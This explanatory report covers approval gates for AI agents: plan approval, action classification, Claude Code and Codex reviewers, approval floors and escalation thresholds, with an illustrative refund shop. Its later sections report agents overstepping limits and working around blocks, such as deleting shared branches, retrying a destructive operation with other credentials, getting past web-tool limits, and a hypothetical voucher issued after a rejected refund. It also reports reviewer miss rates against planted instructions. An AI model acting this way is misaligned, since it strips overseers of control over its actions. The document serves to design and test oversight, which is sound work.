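Magentic-UI is a Microsoft prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It drafts a plan as a list of plain-language steps, which the user can edit or comment on and must accept before anything runs. During execution, a lead agent repeatedly checks whether the plan still fits. If it doesn't, the system drafts a new plan, which the user must also approve. Separate approval checks on irreversible actions still apply after the user accepts a plan.

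Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for about an hour each. Participants often edited the plan before execution, usually because of a subjective preference. This fits the suspicion that many of the plans rejected in Claude Code were not wrong. Ten of the 12 also changed something while the agent was running, with varying success, and three were disappointed that it did not adopt their changes. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan when they had just requested the change themselves.

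In a larger test, a language model played the role of the user. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the agent alone answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user that had extra information about each question, including a human-written solution plan, the figure rose to 51.9%. This is weak evidence about the effect of planning, because the simulated user not only commented on the plan but also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks.

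The other system is Cocoa, which Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built for researchers who work with scientific literature. Feng was also the first author of the paper on the five user roles, but with a different team. Each step of a Cocoa plan is assigned to either the user or the agent, and the user can reassign, change or rerun it at any time. If a user rewrites a step so heavily that the later ones no longer make sense, the system replaces those later steps.

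In a lab study, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent. They completed 86 plan steps in Cocoa, edited 28 of them and reassigned 15, and the system triggered replanning 14 times. The median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat. Ratings of general usefulness did not differ. Participants often changed the plan because of what the early steps had produced. One reran a paper search to cover preferred conferences and journals, then updated the later steps to match.

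In the lab, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, especially those that called for strategic judgement or close reading. One often kept the last step because it concerned the project's new idea, which they didn't trust the agent to handle.

The Cocoa results concern control and satisfaction, not error rates. Still, they suggest that approving a plan doesn't settle the rest of the work, at least in research, where people find out what they want as they go. Refunds are more predictable, so the shop can probably foresee most of what a lookup might reveal and write it into the plan.

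### Who makes the planning decisions in practice

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the source of the figures Osmani cites, that people make about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions in Claude Code. The analysis covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude.

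The definition of planning is broad, covering what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Somebody who types "fix the login page and make sure the tests pass" has made at least two planning decisions without drafting, reading or approving a plan. The 70% therefore measures who sets the direction, not how many users review a list of steps before the agent starts. The analysis also leaves out non-interactive use, where people presumably decide less.

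Claude took an average of about ten actions per user message, but about eight in sessions where users made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. An agent that does the planning tends to work for longer between messages, which counts against the view that automated planning is a minor privilege. The pattern may not be causal, since users may hand over the planning in tasks that need many routine actions anyway. Long stretches between messages also aren't always a sign of neglect. Claude took about 12 actions per message for users with expert knowledge of the task and about five for novices.

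### When software starts choosing the actions

Older research on automation suggests another drawback of handing over planning, which appears only when the software fails. In the four-stage scheme of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, planning belongs mostly to the third stage, selecting a decision or action. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, examined how human performance changes as automation moves through those stages. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation.

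People who worked with more automation tended to perform better as long as it worked (the average rank correlation was 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1). When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation tended to do worse (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that also chooses actions. A likely explanation is that people who choose the actions themselves understand the situation better.

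The −0.90 is less precise than it looks. It means the ranking of conditions was almost always the same, not that performance fell by 90%. Only some of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the researchers identified the boundary after seeing the data. Later work is consistent with the finding, though. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people detected conflicts between aircraft in simulated air traffic control. When the automation missed a conflict, those with the lower degree of automation resolved it faster. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* summarises an earlier series of experiments by Kaber and Endsley, which found that shared planning with a final human decision was among the best arrangements.

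Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such results carry over to real workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on levels of automation are a poor basis for predicting how people will perform in complex ones. The refund desk is also under less time pressure than a control room handling converging aircraft, since an employee who has to take over a case can spend an hour on it.

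The more plausible danger for the shop is that employees gradually lose the skill of planning. An employee who hasn't worked out a refund in six months may no longer notice that a plan lacks a step. None of these experiments shows whether reading and approving an agent's plans is enough to maintain that skill. The shop could guard against the loss with fairly little extra work by having employees plan a few cases a week themselves before they see the agent's version.

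### A separate entry for planning

On this evidence, planning should have its own axis, and the gates on actions should stay. Treating plan approval as the main gate relies too heavily on reviewers, who accepted most of the flawed plans in the one direct test, and on agents, which can fail even with a good plan. Placing planning at the bottom of the ladder ignores the steps a plan leaves out and the likely effect on the people who will have to step in.

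Cost matters too, and it depends on how many consequential steps a plan contains. Approving a plan for twenty database changes could replace twenty separate approvals. A refund plan contains only one payment, so approving the plan instead of the payment still takes an employee 4 minutes and costs the shop 2 euros, but it gives the shop a chance to notice a missing step.

For small refunds, the shop can get that benefit from one careful review of a reusable plan. Magentic-UI lets users save a plan and run it again on similar tasks. An employee could likewise approve a standard plan for refunds under 100 euros, and the agent would fill in the order and the amount for each of the hundreds of cases a day. Larger refunds can have their own plan, which an employee reads each time. For account deletions, an employee should decide what to do and also approve the deletion itself, because one mistake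 costs 5,000 euros.

### A refund plan and what its approval covers

Suppose a customer writes that four lamps, at 60 euros each, arrived broken. The claim comes to 240 euros, so the shop's rules require an employee's approval. The agent drafts this plan:

1. Read the order and the delivery record.
2. Look for earlier refunds on this order and subtract them from the claim.
3. Compare the customer's photos with the refund rules, and count only the lamps that are visibly broken.
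4. Pay the remaining amount, at most 240 euros, to the card used for the purchase, after holding the payment for an hour.
5. Tell the customer the amount and close the case.

By approving the plan, the employee authorises the agent to read the records of this one order, make one payment of up to 240 euros to one card, and send one message. The approval does not cover a second payment, a voucher, a change of address or anything to do with the customer's account. If the agent finds an earlier refund of 60 euros, it can pay 180 euros without asking again, because the plan allows for this.

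Here the employee approves a rule before anyone has opened the delivery record or looked for earlier refunds. The shop could instead let the agent complete steps 1 to 3 before it asks for approval, because those steps only read data. The employee would then see a definite amount and the reasons for it. But the agent would already have decided which records to look at, and the employee may be less likely to wonder what is missing. The early review seems better for unusual claims, and the late review is probably enough for familiar ones.

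### When the approval lapses

An approval should cover only what the employee could judge at the time. Feng and colleagues propose a similar rule for certificates that state an agent's maximum level of autonomy. A certificate would become invalid if the agent got a new tool or moved to a new environment, though renewal could be quick when the change was minor. For the broken lamps, the following deviations should void the approval.

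| Deviation | Example | What the employee has not judged |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The payment system is down, so the agent prepares to issue a voucher | Whether a voucher settles the claim |
| New recipient | The customer asks for the money on a different card | Whose card it is |
| Higher amount | Postage raises the claim to 255 euros | Whether the shop owes the extra 15 euros |
| Irreversible step | The agent wants to pay at once, without the one-hour hold | Losing the chance to cancel |
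| Skipped check | The search for earlier refunds fails, and the agent wants to pay anyway | The risk of paying twice |

The skipped check is the easiest to overlook, because everything the agent does is in the plan. The agent can make other changes without a new approval, such as repeating a failed lookup, reading the records in a different order or choosing how to word the message.

The agent should not be the only judge of whether it has deviated from the plan. In Magentic-UI, the lead agent decides when to return to planning, so an agent that strays without noticing might carry on. The shop can add a small conventional program that compares each tool call with the approved plan before the call goes through. The plan then has to store the tool, the recipient, the maximum amount and the required checks as separate fields, alongside the sentences that the employee reads. Comparing tool names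 alone would not be enough, because in the failures that He and colleagues analysed, the agent often chose the right action and then filled in a wrong value.

When an approval lapses, the agent should stop before the deviating step and show the employee what has changed, without asking them to review the whole plan again. If the employee requested the change, that request can count as the approval, provided that the requested change is the only difference between the old and new plans. This would spare people the double approval that annoyed some users of Magentic-UI, and comparing the plans would also reveal when the agent ignored a request or changed something else.

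If 20 of every 100 approved plans deviate and each deviation needs a full review, these interruptions add 20 reviews, which take 80 minutes and cost the shop 40 euros in total. The shop can avoid much of this by keeping a list of the reasons for the deviations. If postage is the usual cause, the next version of the plan can allow up to 15 euros for it.

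## Deciding which actions must stop for approval

An employee who approves the plan for the four broken lamps also approves one payment of up to 240 euros. Most of the agent's work doesn't get this kind of approval. The agent looks up hundreds of orders a day, writes to customers and pays small refunds under a standard plan, and these are too many steps for an employee to approve one by one. The shop has to decide which actions must stop for approval, and whether a person or a program then approves or rejects them.

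### Sorting actions by what a mistake would do

The first step is to list everything the agent can read, change or send, and to group these into action classes by effect rather than by task. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) describes an agent that removes phishing messages from staff mailboxes. It can read every mailbox safely, but one wrong deletion may permanently destroy a legitimate message.

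Zeltser sets the autonomy level for each kind of action by how much harm a mistake could do and whether someone can undo it. Experience with coding agents suggests also rating whether the action affects outsiders and whether the agent is authorised to take it.

- **Reversibility.** Can the shop undo the action, for how long, and does it need anyone's cooperation? The one-hour hold makes a refund fully reversible, but only for that hour.
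- **Size of possible harm.** The worst plausible mistake matters more than the typical one. Anthropic grades incidents from 0, for a reversible slip such as overwriting a scratch file, through 7, for deleting rows from a live database, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. That scale merges size with reversibility. A company writing rules should keep them apart, because a hold or a backup can change one without the other.
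- **Effect on outsiders.** Does the action reach people who never agreed to deal with the agent, or work that belongs to somebody else?
- **Clarity of authorisation.** Did someone with the right to decide ask for this action on this target, or did the agent infer it from a general goal?

The shop then tries the four possible treatments from strictest to loosest and gives each class the first one that fits:

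1. Forbid the action if nobody who works with the agent could properly authorise it.
2. Send it to a person if it is irreversible and could do serious harm, or if no standing instruction covers it.
3. Send it to an automated reviewer if it is usually harmless and a program could recognise the bad cases.
4. Let it run freely if it changes nothing, or if a mistake would be small and the shop could undo it.

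Working in this order prevents a good rating from offsetting a bad one. For example, a wrong deletion can't be undone, even if customers requested nearly all the deletions the agent proposes.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Worst plausible harm | Who else it affects | Authorisation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | Very small | Nobody, if the data stays inside | The open case | Runs freely |
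| Refund under 100 euros | For one hour | About 80 euros | The customer | The standard plan | Runs freely, up to a total per order |
| Message to a customer | No | A false promise, or another customer's address | The customer, perhaps others | Covers the topic, not the wording | Automated reviewer |
| Refund of 100 euros or more | For one hour | Several hundred euros | The customer | None until an employee gives it | Person |
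| Account deletion | No | 5,000 euros | The customer | Often vague | Person, every time |
| Sending customer records to an outside address | No | Every customer's data | All customers | Nobody at the support desk can give it | Forbidden |

The message to the customer is the hardest action to classify. The shop can't recall it, and it is the only permitted way for information the agent has read to leave the company, though it seems less harmful than any other action except the lookup. An automated reviewer can check that the recipient is the customer in the case and that the amount in the message matches the payment. Small refunds don't need this kind of reviewer because a conventional program can compare the amount with the limit.

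Zeltser's table also has columns for the harm that remains possible despite the gate and for the person accountable for the agent's actions. For account deletions, the remaining harm would include the four in ten wrongful deletions that the shop's reviewers miss.

### What "clean up old branches" permits

Authorisation is the easiest of the four ratings to get wrong, because a vague request can look like permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the coding agent to "clean up old branches". (A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and copies may exist on a developer's computer and a shared server.) The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

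The user may have meant only the local copies. The request didn't specify which branches count as old, where they are, or whether anyone else still needs them, so the agent guessed all three. If it had moved the branches to an archive, a wrong guess would have taken a few minutes to fix. A wrong guess about a deletion may cause a permanent loss, so an irreversible action needs a much more specific request than a reversible one.

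In the shop, a customer might write "please remove my details", which could refer to the newsletter, a saved card or the whole account. The agent can take the customer off the newsletter, which is easy to undo, and ask whether they wanted anything else removed. Before deleting an account, it should state which account it would delete and what else the customer would lose, such as the order history and any unspent credit. The customer's confirmation establishes what they want, but an employee still decides whether to go ahead with the deletion.

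### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic's auto mode sorts actions in software work in a similar way. It was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). An action passes through up to four steps.

1. A fixed allow-list lets through tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. Users can add their own permissions, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to run arbitrary code.
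2. The agent may edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review those edits and undo them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate call to an AI model. This includes shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project. The first stage gives only a yes or a no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage considers the same input again and reasons before it decides.
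4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. After three consecutive denials, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the decision passes to the user. If no user is present, the process ends.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks relevant facts. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

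More than twenty default rules define what the classifier should block. They cover irreversible loss, data leaks, weakened security, reliance on untrusted code or services, and actions that skip a review or affect other people's work. Since August 2026, the classifier is also supposed to refuse any action that sends code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user requests it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

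Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrong blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions, but it also more than doubles the number of overreaching actions let through. The miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix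 this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, reported in August, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. The tests used artificial attacks more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so they don't show whether the earlier 17% has fallen. One recent change addresses the missing facts by giving the classifier the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work.

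### How Codex separates the boundary from the reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a technical boundary around the agent, called a sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three separate settings. The sandbox determines which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when the agent has to ask. A third setting determines whether the user or a reviewing agent called Auto-review answers. A company can therefore have Auto-review replace the user without giving the agent more access, or restrict access further without changing the reviewer.

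By default, a command that stays inside the sandbox runs without review. For commands that reach outside it, written rules may allow that type of command, forbid it or require approval. When approval is required, a reviewing agent considers the user's intent, the context, the security policy and the likely impact. It gives reasons for any denial, and repeated denials end the run. OpenAI sets some of these limits centrally for its own staff, so they can't switch the sandbox off (OpenAI, 2026). Its network policy lets the agent reach a list of expected addresses, blocks another list and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

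*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have caused an interruption under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

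In a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%, so it rarely gets in the way. Trębacz and colleagues tested its safety separately, using mostly artificial cases. It denied 90.3% of overreaching actions. It also denied 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions in three categories of attack, but 90.2% once the test included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Many of the additional misses were actions it had rated as not serious enough to block, and the researchers often agreed.

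The miss rates of 10% for Codex and 17% for Claude Code aren't directly comparable, because one test used invented cases and the other used real ones, and the two reviewers receive different actions. Claude Code's auto mode checks shell commands even when they affect only the project. Codex's auto-review by default covers only actions that cross the sandbox boundary, so it would never receive a command that wrecks files inside the sandbox. The shop would have the same problem if it put its whole customer database inside a sandbox, because no reviewer would see a deletion there.

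A newer evaluation that Anthropic commissioned tested July 2026 versions of Codex and Claude Code against planted instructions. With Auto-review, 5.83% of the attacks on Codex succeeded, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access and no reviewer. None succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no reviewer, so most of the difference between the products probably comes from the agents' models and not from the gates. OpenAI had updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

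### When nobody has stated the limits

Both products did much worse in the newest independent comparison. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files or branches. Many requests did not specify the exact targets. The researchers recorded each action that reached the reviewer and compared the reviewer's decision with an answer key. They then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as only files that belong to this user, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

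| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | 54% (13 of 24) | 93% (78 of 84) |
| Permitted actions blocked, original request | 37% | 10% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | 8% | 20–26% |
| Permitted actions blocked, scope stated | 2% | 3% |

With the original requests, neither reviewer blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The two columns aren't a fair comparison of the reviewers, because each judged its own agent's actions and the Codex agent proposed far more bad ones. The decisions also vary from run to run. In three rounds on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer approved 13, 10 and 16.

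These rates are far worse than the companies' own, mainly because of how the test works. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, which include some by a third product, Qwen Code, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no reviewer could have known it. The reviewers could still have treated the missing information as a reason to ask, but mostly they didn't. Stronger models didn't reliably help. A larger OpenAI model approved 82 of the 84 bad Codex actions, while the standard one approved 77.

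Stating the scope also changed what the agents attempted. When all three repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a busy manager's instructions often won't be. Even so, writing down whose accounts, which orders and how much money the agent may handle looks like the easiest improvement the shop can make.

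Two kinds of error remained even when the limits were clear. Codex rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run, it rated 76 of the out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of those it also considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. Approving them might have been reasonable if the requests had set no limit, but they had. The shop's reviewer should treat a stated limit as binding, even when crossing it would do little damage.

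The other errors came from missing facts. A command to cancel job 4711 doesn't show whose job it is. In a common test across ten model settings, reviewers with clear rules approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them. This is a drawback of Anthropic's decision to hide those results from its classifier. The shop can avoid the trade-off by having the gate look up the account in the database itself instead of relying on the agent's description or text that a customer wrote.

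### Judging the effect instead of the command

The wording of some commands doesn't show whether they need approval. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out temporary files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, with different clean-up instructions, it deletes the source code and its history.

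The Caper system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which connections it attempted. A reviewing model compares this short report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, the system restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

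An agent with no approval step caused harm in 19.7% of 682 tasks with a hidden danger, compared with 14.8% under auto mode and 6.7% under Caper. Wu and colleagues used the same non-Anthropic models throughout to keep the comparison even, so the 14.8% isn't a measurement of Claude Code as Anthropic sells it. A second test paired harmful tools with harmless ones that had the same name and command. Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report of effects and 1.0% with it. The report therefore helped the reviewer stop more harmful actions while blocking fewer legitimate ones.

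The study also included a system that lets the agent act, shows it what changed and relies on it to undo any damage. Harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks, no better than with no approval, partly because nobody can take back a leaked password. An action should count as reversible only if all its effects can be undone, including any disclosure of information.

A preview of this kind would suit account deletions. The agent prepares the deletion in a copy of the database, and the employee sees that it would remove one account, 14 past orders and 35 euros of unspent credit. If the customer only wanted to leave the newsletter, the employee can easily see that deletion is the wrong action. A preview doesn't work for messages to customers, because their effects occur outside the shop's systems.

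### The approval floor

An approval floor is the set of actions that always need a person's authorisation, whatever the agent's record and however confident it is. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that irreversible actions with wide effects belong there when a mistake would do more harm than the available evidence can justify risking. A company may never collect enough cases to learn how often a rare disaster happens, even if every case so far has gone well. Success with other actions doesn't provide the missing evidence, since hundreds of successful service restarts don't show whether the agent can safely replace a shared password.

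Jarmak's policy approves service restarts in advance but requires a new confirmation for each branch deletion and each command that overwrites shared history. Jarmak offers it as an illustration and has no data showing that these classes of action are the right ones for anyone else. Anthropic has an interest in promoting auto mode, but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

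A floor makes customers wait longer for deletions, and every class of action the shop adds to it gives employees more requests to approve with little scrutiny. The shop should therefore include only a few classes. Account deletions belong on the floor, and so does any change to the agent's own limits, since an agent that can raise its refund limit effectively has no limit. Larger refunds also go to a person for now, but they don't belong on the floor because the shop can cancel them within the hour and might relax the rule once it has evidence.

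An administrator should centrally set the minimum list of actions that always need approval, so that a user in a hurry can't change it. Codex users can approve a type of action for a whole session, which is convenient for routine commands but wrong for deletions. For actions on the list, each approval should cover one named account. Confidence thresholds don't apply to these actions, so an agent that is 99.9% sure about a deletion still has to ask.

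### Gates that don't stop anything

Requiring approval for an action achieves nothing if the action can happen without it. Jarmak points out that an approval step may only record a click. In that case, if the person presses "reject", the log stores the rejection but the software still carries out the action, because nothing connects the log to the command.

Jarmak takes four conditions for effective oversight from a framework by Sterz and colleagues. The person must be able to stop or change the action, see the relevant evidence in time, be free to decide, and intend to do the job. If the person can't stop the action, Jarmak writes, the approval click "records assent but does not control execution". The framework is a proposal that nobody has validated as a universal test, but its first condition is easy to check with a trial run.

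Two of Jarmak's own systems failed such checks. In one, certain actions were supposed to wait in a queue for a person, but scripts could bypass the queue because some components were missing. The other was meant to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, but it stopped enforcing this when a required program wasn't installed. Engineers call this failing open. The safer design fails closed, so a broken gate blocks every action that has to pass through it. Customers then wait for their deletions until somebody repairs the gate, which is annoying but recoverable.

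A written instruction doesn't enforce an approval requirement either. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares rules in a text file with an enforced block, using four coding agents. The block refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. Without it, and with only neutral instructions, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These cases are too few to rank the agents, and most runs probably never test the block. One agent attempted a destructive operation seven times with different credentials, failed each time, and then reported this openly. An agent that treats a refusal as a technical fault may keep trying, and only an enforced block prevents a later attempt from succeeding.

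Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes similar behaviour outside a designed test. In some cases Claude worked around a restriction on data instead of stopping, and in others it got past limits on its own web tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, but it doesn't give a rate for how often they occur. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the company responded by removing live web access from all its internal tests. Withdrawing a permission in this way is more dependable than adding another instruction about how to behave.

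The shop's agent is most likely to get around a gate by making an ordinary substitution. If an employee rejects a refund of 180 euros, a helpful agent might issue a voucher for the same amount. The gate should therefore cover every way of giving a customer something of value. The payment and deletion credentials should also be kept behind the gate so that the agent can't use them directly.

The shop can check in an hour, using a test copy of the system, whether its approval gates actually stop actions. An employee rejects a deletion and checks that the account still exists, then approves another and changes the account number before it runs, which should void the approval. They reject a refund and ask the agent to satisfy the customer some other way, to see whether it gets around the rejection. Finally, they switch off the approval service and request a deletion. If the account is deleted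 anyway, the system records approvals without requiring them.

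## Setting the confidence threshold for asking a person

The shop's agent pays every refund under 100 euros without asking, even when its confidence is low. With a confidence threshold, it would still pay refunds by itself in clear cases but pass doubtful ones to an employee. The shop has to choose the confidence level below which a case counts as doubtful.

### Three conditions for asking

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, states the usual rule for escalation, which means passing a decision from the agent to a person. The agent escalates if at least one of three conditions holds:

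p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds B

p is the estimated probability that the action is right, τ (tau) is the confidence threshold, and B is the most the agent may spend without asking. Because "or" joins the three conditions, the agent must ask a person if any one of them is met, even when its confidence is high.

If a reversible action turns out to be wrong, the shop can still find the mistake and undo it, but for an irreversible action the estimate made beforehand is the only protection. The spending limit keeps each loss small when an agent is confidently wrong in the same way many times. For example, if a new kind of faked photo fools the agent, it will be as sure about the hundredth fake as about the first. The limit also marks where the agent's authority ends, however confident it is, just as a clerk who may approve 100 euros can't approve 500 because they feel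 certain.

Taken literally, the second condition would stop far too many actions. The shop can't recall an email, so an employee would have to read about a thousand messages a day. The irreversible set should therefore be the approval floor, which for the shop is mainly account deletions. Refunds of 100 euros or more already go to an employee, so the shop only has to choose τ for smaller refunds.

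### Deriving the threshold from costs

If the agent acts without a review, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L, where L is the loss from an error. A reviewer who catches a share r of the errors prevents that share of the loss, and the review costs c. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × r × L > c

Solving for p gives the threshold:

τ = 1 − c/(rL)

A review costs the shop 2 euros, a wrong refund 80 euros and a wrongful deletion 5,000 euros.

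| Action | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 100% | 0.975 |
| Refund | 60% | 0.958 |
| Refund | 13.6% | 0.816 |
| Account deletion | 60% | 0.9993 |

The shop's reviewers catch 60% of errors, so the agent should ask about any small refund that it is less than 95.8% sure is correct. The threshold rises with the loss, reaching 98.9% if a wrong refund would cost 300 euros, which is one reason to treat large refunds more strictly. The 13.6% catch rate comes from an experiment on human review, discussed later.

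For deletions, a threshold of 0.9993 in effect means always asking, because hardly any confidence estimate is precise enough to separate 99.9% from 99.95%. The shop also couldn't easily show that the agent is good enough. By the formula in Lonkar (2026), *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, it would need about 4,500 independent deletions in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,500.

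The formula for τ assumes that p is accurate, which the shop has to test separately. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that with accurate estimates and a perfect human, 1 − c/L is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. They also show that a constant bias in the estimates has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the agent overstates its chances by 3 percentage points, a threshold of 0.958 works like one of 0.928.

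### Why a weak reviewer lowers the threshold

The agent can act alone more often when the reviewer is worse. For example, if a refund has a 90% chance of being right, the expected loss without a review is 8 euros.

| Reviewer catches | Cost of the review plus errors missed | Cheaper choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 euros | Review | 2.00 euros |
| 60% | 5.20 euros | Review | 5.20 euros |
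| 13.6% | 8.91 euros | No review | 8.00 euros |

In the last row, the threshold is lower because the review is hardly worth paying for. The agent has not improved, and the shop loses four times as much on this case as it would with a perfect reviewer.

When the threshold falls for this reason, more wrong refunds go out. The change could still look like progress, because the agent asks less often, customers get their money sooner, and the shop spends less on reviews. The shop should improve the review or reduce the possible loss, for instance with a lower refund limit. If reviewers caught less than 2.5% of errors, then under the formula the agent would never ask about a refund, however unsure it was. For deletions, the threshold is still 0.997 even with a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors.

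Lonkar instead models human error as a fixed probability that a reviewed item is wrong, regardless of how likely it was to be wrong before review. The threshold becomes 1 − c/L minus that probability. With a 2% chance of error after review, the threshold for refunds is 0.955. This version suits a reviewer who works out the refund from scratch and may introduce mistakes. The catch rate fits the shop better, because employees there look at the agent's proposal and either notice an error or miss it.

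### Counting the good actions that reviewers block

So far, a needless review costs 2 euros and nothing else. But reviewers also reject some refunds that the shop owes. Let w be the share of correct actions that they wrongly reject, and b the cost of each such rejection. The agent should then ask when

(1 − p) × r × L > c + p × w × b

and the threshold becomes (rL − c)/(rL + wb). If employees wrongly reject 5% of good refunds and each rejection costs the shop 20 euros in complaints and lost custom, the threshold falls from 0.958 to 0.939. It falls further for customers whose business the shop can't afford to lose.

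Companies can also find the threshold by testing different ones on past cases. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which deals with content moderation, adds up the cost of missed errors, useful reviews and unnecessary reviews for each threshold, then picks the one with the best total. This works without a formula, but the past cases must have known answers.

A threshold is only as useful as the risk score it is applied to, so even sensible penalties for errors can lead to a rule that automates almost nothing. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) set a penalty of 1 for escalating an action needlessly, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should never run. An AI model then rated the risk of 125 coding actions, most of them deliberately difficult. The ratings did not separate the dangerous actions from the safe ones well enough, so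 the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate nearly every action.

### Why the model shouldn't choose its own threshold

The simplest way to set up escalation is to tell the agent to ask a person when it is unsure. Each model then applies its own threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these hidden thresholds in eight models, on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. For each case, the model received the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases, made its prediction, and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

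The estimated threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning that they would mostly escalate even when told that the rule was always right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so an organization that switched models could change its escalation policy without noticing.

Telling the models about the penalties helped some of them. In one test, the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for escalating, so the right threshold was 75%. GPT-5-mini chose the option with the lower expected penalty 65% of the time without this information, and 87% of the time with it and more time to reason. Training another model to write out the penalty calculation raised its score to almost 100%, including on a task it had not seen in training. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the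 trained model used a made-up one, and its score fell to about 84%.

These were small or older models, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably. But an ordinary program can compare a number with 0.958 without any training. The shop should take the agent's estimate, do the comparison outside the model, and keep τ in a settings file where someone can look it up.

### Chow's rule and two later versions

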